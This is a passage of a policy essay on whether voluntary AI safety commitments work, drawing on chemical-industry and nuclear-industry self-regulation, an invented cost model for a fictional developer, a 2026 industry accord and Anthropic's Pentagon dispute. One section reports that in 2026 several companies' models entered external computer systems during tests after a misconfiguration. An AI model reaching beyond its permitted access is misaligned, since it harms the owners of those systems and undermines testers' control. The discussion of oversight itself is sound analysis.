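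Officials can also buy the companies' judgement instead of developing their own. Contracts quoted by the AI Now Institute had frontier AI companies provide the US Defense Department with "risk forecasting" about dangers their own products might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called it a conflict of interest to trust companies to report their own risks. The department could reasonably want to hear what developers expect from their next models, but it would need its own experts to tell whether a forecast left something out.

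### The case against promises

A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces only criticism. Wang and colleagues note that it can also carry out only part of its promise, or do the work in a way nobody can verify, while the public assumes something has changed. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing the computation that runs finished models and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Three of the measures it considers could not work under that approach because nobody outside the industry could vouch for the results.

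Criticism sometimes leads developers to disclose more. Google named UK AISI as a tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro after British lawmakers complained, but the lawmakers could complain only because they could see that information was missing.

Companies can also revise their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six criteria for good governance, and points out that no institution can use them to make a developer change, delay or withdraw a model. Laws change too, but a company decides for itself whether to loosen its own promise, and profits if it does.

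Competition makes this worse, because a careful company can lose customers to a careless one. Even so, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing OpenAI's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". This halt and Anthropic's pause in November show that executives do not always put speed first, though both companies remain free to restart.

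The last objection is that promises give legislators a reason to wait, which may be what the companies want. Lenox (2004) writes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that industries regulate themselves partly to avoid costly government intervention. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the example of electric utilities that opposed rules on toxic coal ash and followed a voluntary plan instead. The federal environmental regulator stepped back, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

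The same chapter describes a voluntary programme that, from 2004, let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

These cases do not prove that the promises caused the delay. Political opposition had already blocked rules on coal ash, and the bank programme filled a gap that Congress had left. A voluntary plan may be what remains when a law cannot pass, but it can still do harm if officials treat the problem as solved.

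### When a company keeps its word

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose Larch's developer has promised to wait four weeks for outside tests before releasing its model. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise when

*cost of delay < chance of detection × loss if caught.*

The numbers in this example are invented. Each week of delay costs the company $10 million in sales, so waiting four weeks for the test costs $40 million. If the company skips the test, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out, in which case it will lose $300 million in business. The company waits because its expected loss from skipping the test is $60 million, which is more than the cost of waiting.

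Then a rival releases a similar model. Customers start to switch, and each week of delay now costs the company $25 million. Waiting would cost $100 million in total, while the expected loss from breaking the promise is still $60 million, so the company breaks it even though Larch is no safer than before.

| Situation | Cost of delay | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does the company wait? |
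|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $40m | 20% | $300m | $60m | Yes |
| Rival releases a model | $100m | 20% | $300m | $60m | No |
| Rival, plus an outside auditor | $100m | 80% | $300m | $240m | Yes |
| Rival, plus a $1m fine | $100m | 20% | $301m | $60.2m | No |
| Rival, plus a $600m fine | $100m | 20% | $900m | $180m | Yes |
| Law makes the rival wait too | $40m | 20% | $300m | $60m | Yes |

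The $1 million fine is the maximum for one violation of SB 53. In this example, a fine would have to exceed $200 million to change the decision. The EU could impose the $600 million fine on a company with $20 billion in annual turnover. No fine is needed in the last row, because a rule that binds both developers removes most of the cost of being careful.

So far the company can only wait or cheat, but a voluntary policy also lets it openly rewrite its promise. Suppose rewriting would cost it $50 million in bad publicity. Waiting is still cheapest before the rival's release, but rewriting is cheapest afterwards. An auditor raises the cost of cheating to $240 million but leaves the cost of rewriting at $50 million, so the company drops the promise and passes its audit. To prevent this, someone other than the company has to set the minimum requirements.

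The calculation leaves out executives' consciences and, more importantly, the harm to everyone else. If Larch helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could be many times what its developer is worth, but the developer cannot lose more than it has. Even a perfectly enforced penalty after the event might therefore be too small to make a purely selfish company careful enough.

### The chemical industry's promise

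Chemical companies faced a similar loss of trust in the 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, and by 1990 14% of the American public viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% a decade earlier. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme that had much in common with AI safety frameworks. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits, and each company chose its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members called the programme a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

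To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that federal rules required from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's reported emissions with the amount expected for its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly.

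The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. But a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

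The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a promise works best where the company already has a selfish reason to keep it. Larch's danger is closer to pollution, because strangers would suffer most of the harm.

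The programme may have helped the industry's reputation more reliably than it helped the environment. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after the industry created its self-regulatory body, one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies. This benefits members but also reduces the pressure on them to improve.

The programme made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. The companies that signed the 2026 accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, and this result suggests that auditors will help only if they check the right things and have some power over what happens after the audit.

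### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear companies built a much tougher system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, centered on a new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* describes how it worked in about 2010. Every two years, a team of around 20 people, some on loan from other nuclear companies, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5 and read out all the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's insurer charged lower premiums to sites with better grades.

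INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox, who quote a description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," suggest that the NRC's power to punish explains much of INPO's success.

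The industry has since had far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns. INPO's share of the credit is hard to tell because the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The two bodies still work together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

This arrangement also had drawbacks. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But about twelve times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's reports were private, so the public learned less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, was harsher. It quotes an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

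### Where the comparison with AI fails

As in nuclear power, a few companies in frontier AI share a reputation. An AI catastrophe at one developer would probably bring regulation on all of them, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety.

AI developers have much less reason to help each other than nuclear utilities did. Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), listed several of the nuclear industry's advantages in a presentation: electric utilities mostly served separate regions and competed little, used essentially identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. An inspector on loan from another utility was therefore a useful colleague. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks examining Anthropic's next model would learn the trade secrets Anthropic most wants to protect.

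The law also makes cooperation harder. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can punish its own members, and AI companies have already faced a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care's effect on pollution because thousands of plants had to report the same chemicals in pounds. AI developers choose their own tests, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much catastrophic risk each company creates. Outsiders therefore might not be able to tell if the developers' promises were working no better than Responsible Care did.

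Expertise also costs money. Nuclear companies funded INPO, which matched industry salaries and had a budget of $99 million in 2010, almost ten times what the American government's AI testing centre receives now. AI companies could easily afford an inspectorate of that size, but if it depended on them for its budget, it would need a regulator's backing, as INPO did.

### The 2026 incidents and the accord

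In 2026, several companies' models entered external computer systems during tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that, in its cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

The public record suggests that governments depended mainly on the companies for information. California's law did not require a report on the first known hack, and the EU's AI Office and the Federal Trade Commission asked for information only afterwards. Companies may have briefed some agencies in private.

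Companies published embarrassing facts that California did not require them to report, which partly supports the case for voluntary disclosure. However, the organisations whose systems the models had entered could have gone public themselves, so staying silent was risky. Companies could more freely keep quiet about what happened inside their own offices. For example, no promise required OpenAI to tell a government about the internal warnings that its executives reportedly dismissed.

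The incidents led several technology executives to ask for regulation. On 15 September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that legislators had not reached a consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Congress was already deadlocked two weeks before the companies signed the accord, so the accord cannot have caused the deadlock.

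The accord gave Washington's leaders something to offer other than regulation. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*). Trump had said earlier that day that the government would not limit AI development.

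One argument for the accord is that it leaves companies room to improve safety as well as capabilities, as Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust and warned that hacking incidents would have worse consequences as models improved. Companies were also already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, so the government gained less from the accord than it appeared to.

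The timing was also poor because the president and the Speaker weakened the threat of regulation on the day they accepted the accord. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, concludes that effective programmes rely on that threat or on pressure from outside groups. The accord's text mentions possible future laws, but both leaders had signalled that none was coming soon.

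California instead responded to the same incidents by starting work on stricter rules. The companies' promises did not stop the state from legislating in 2025 and do not seem to be stopping it now. Voluntary promises are therefore most likely to delay oversight where leaders already prefer to avoid it, and most likely to help where a legislature is ready to turn them into law.

### When a government objects to a company's limits

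Governments sometimes resist AI companies' efforts to be more careful. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

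Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

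A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that a general cannot rely on software that a supplier might change or restrict during a war. Khlaaf also objects to AI companies making "risk determinations with life-or-death consequences", but she wants independent assessment of the risks, whereas the Pentagon wanted to use the models without the company's restrictions.

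The dispute can make it more expensive for a developer to keep its word. In the invented example, Larch's developer waits because the delay costs $40 million and cheating would cost $60 million on average. If an impatient government also threatened to cancel a $150 million contract, waiting would cost $190 million and the company would probably give in. It would wait again if an auditor raised the chance of detection to 80%, but the government applying the pressure might not want an auditor.

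Anthropic's limits concerned how a customer could use its models, so the case does not directly test the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. It does show a problem with leaving limits to companies, because the home government that the Seoul commitments treat as a trusted actor in setting thresholds may also be a customer that wants the model without limits. A law passed by Congress on autonomous weapons or surveillance would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers, and a company would no longer have to defend such a limit alone.
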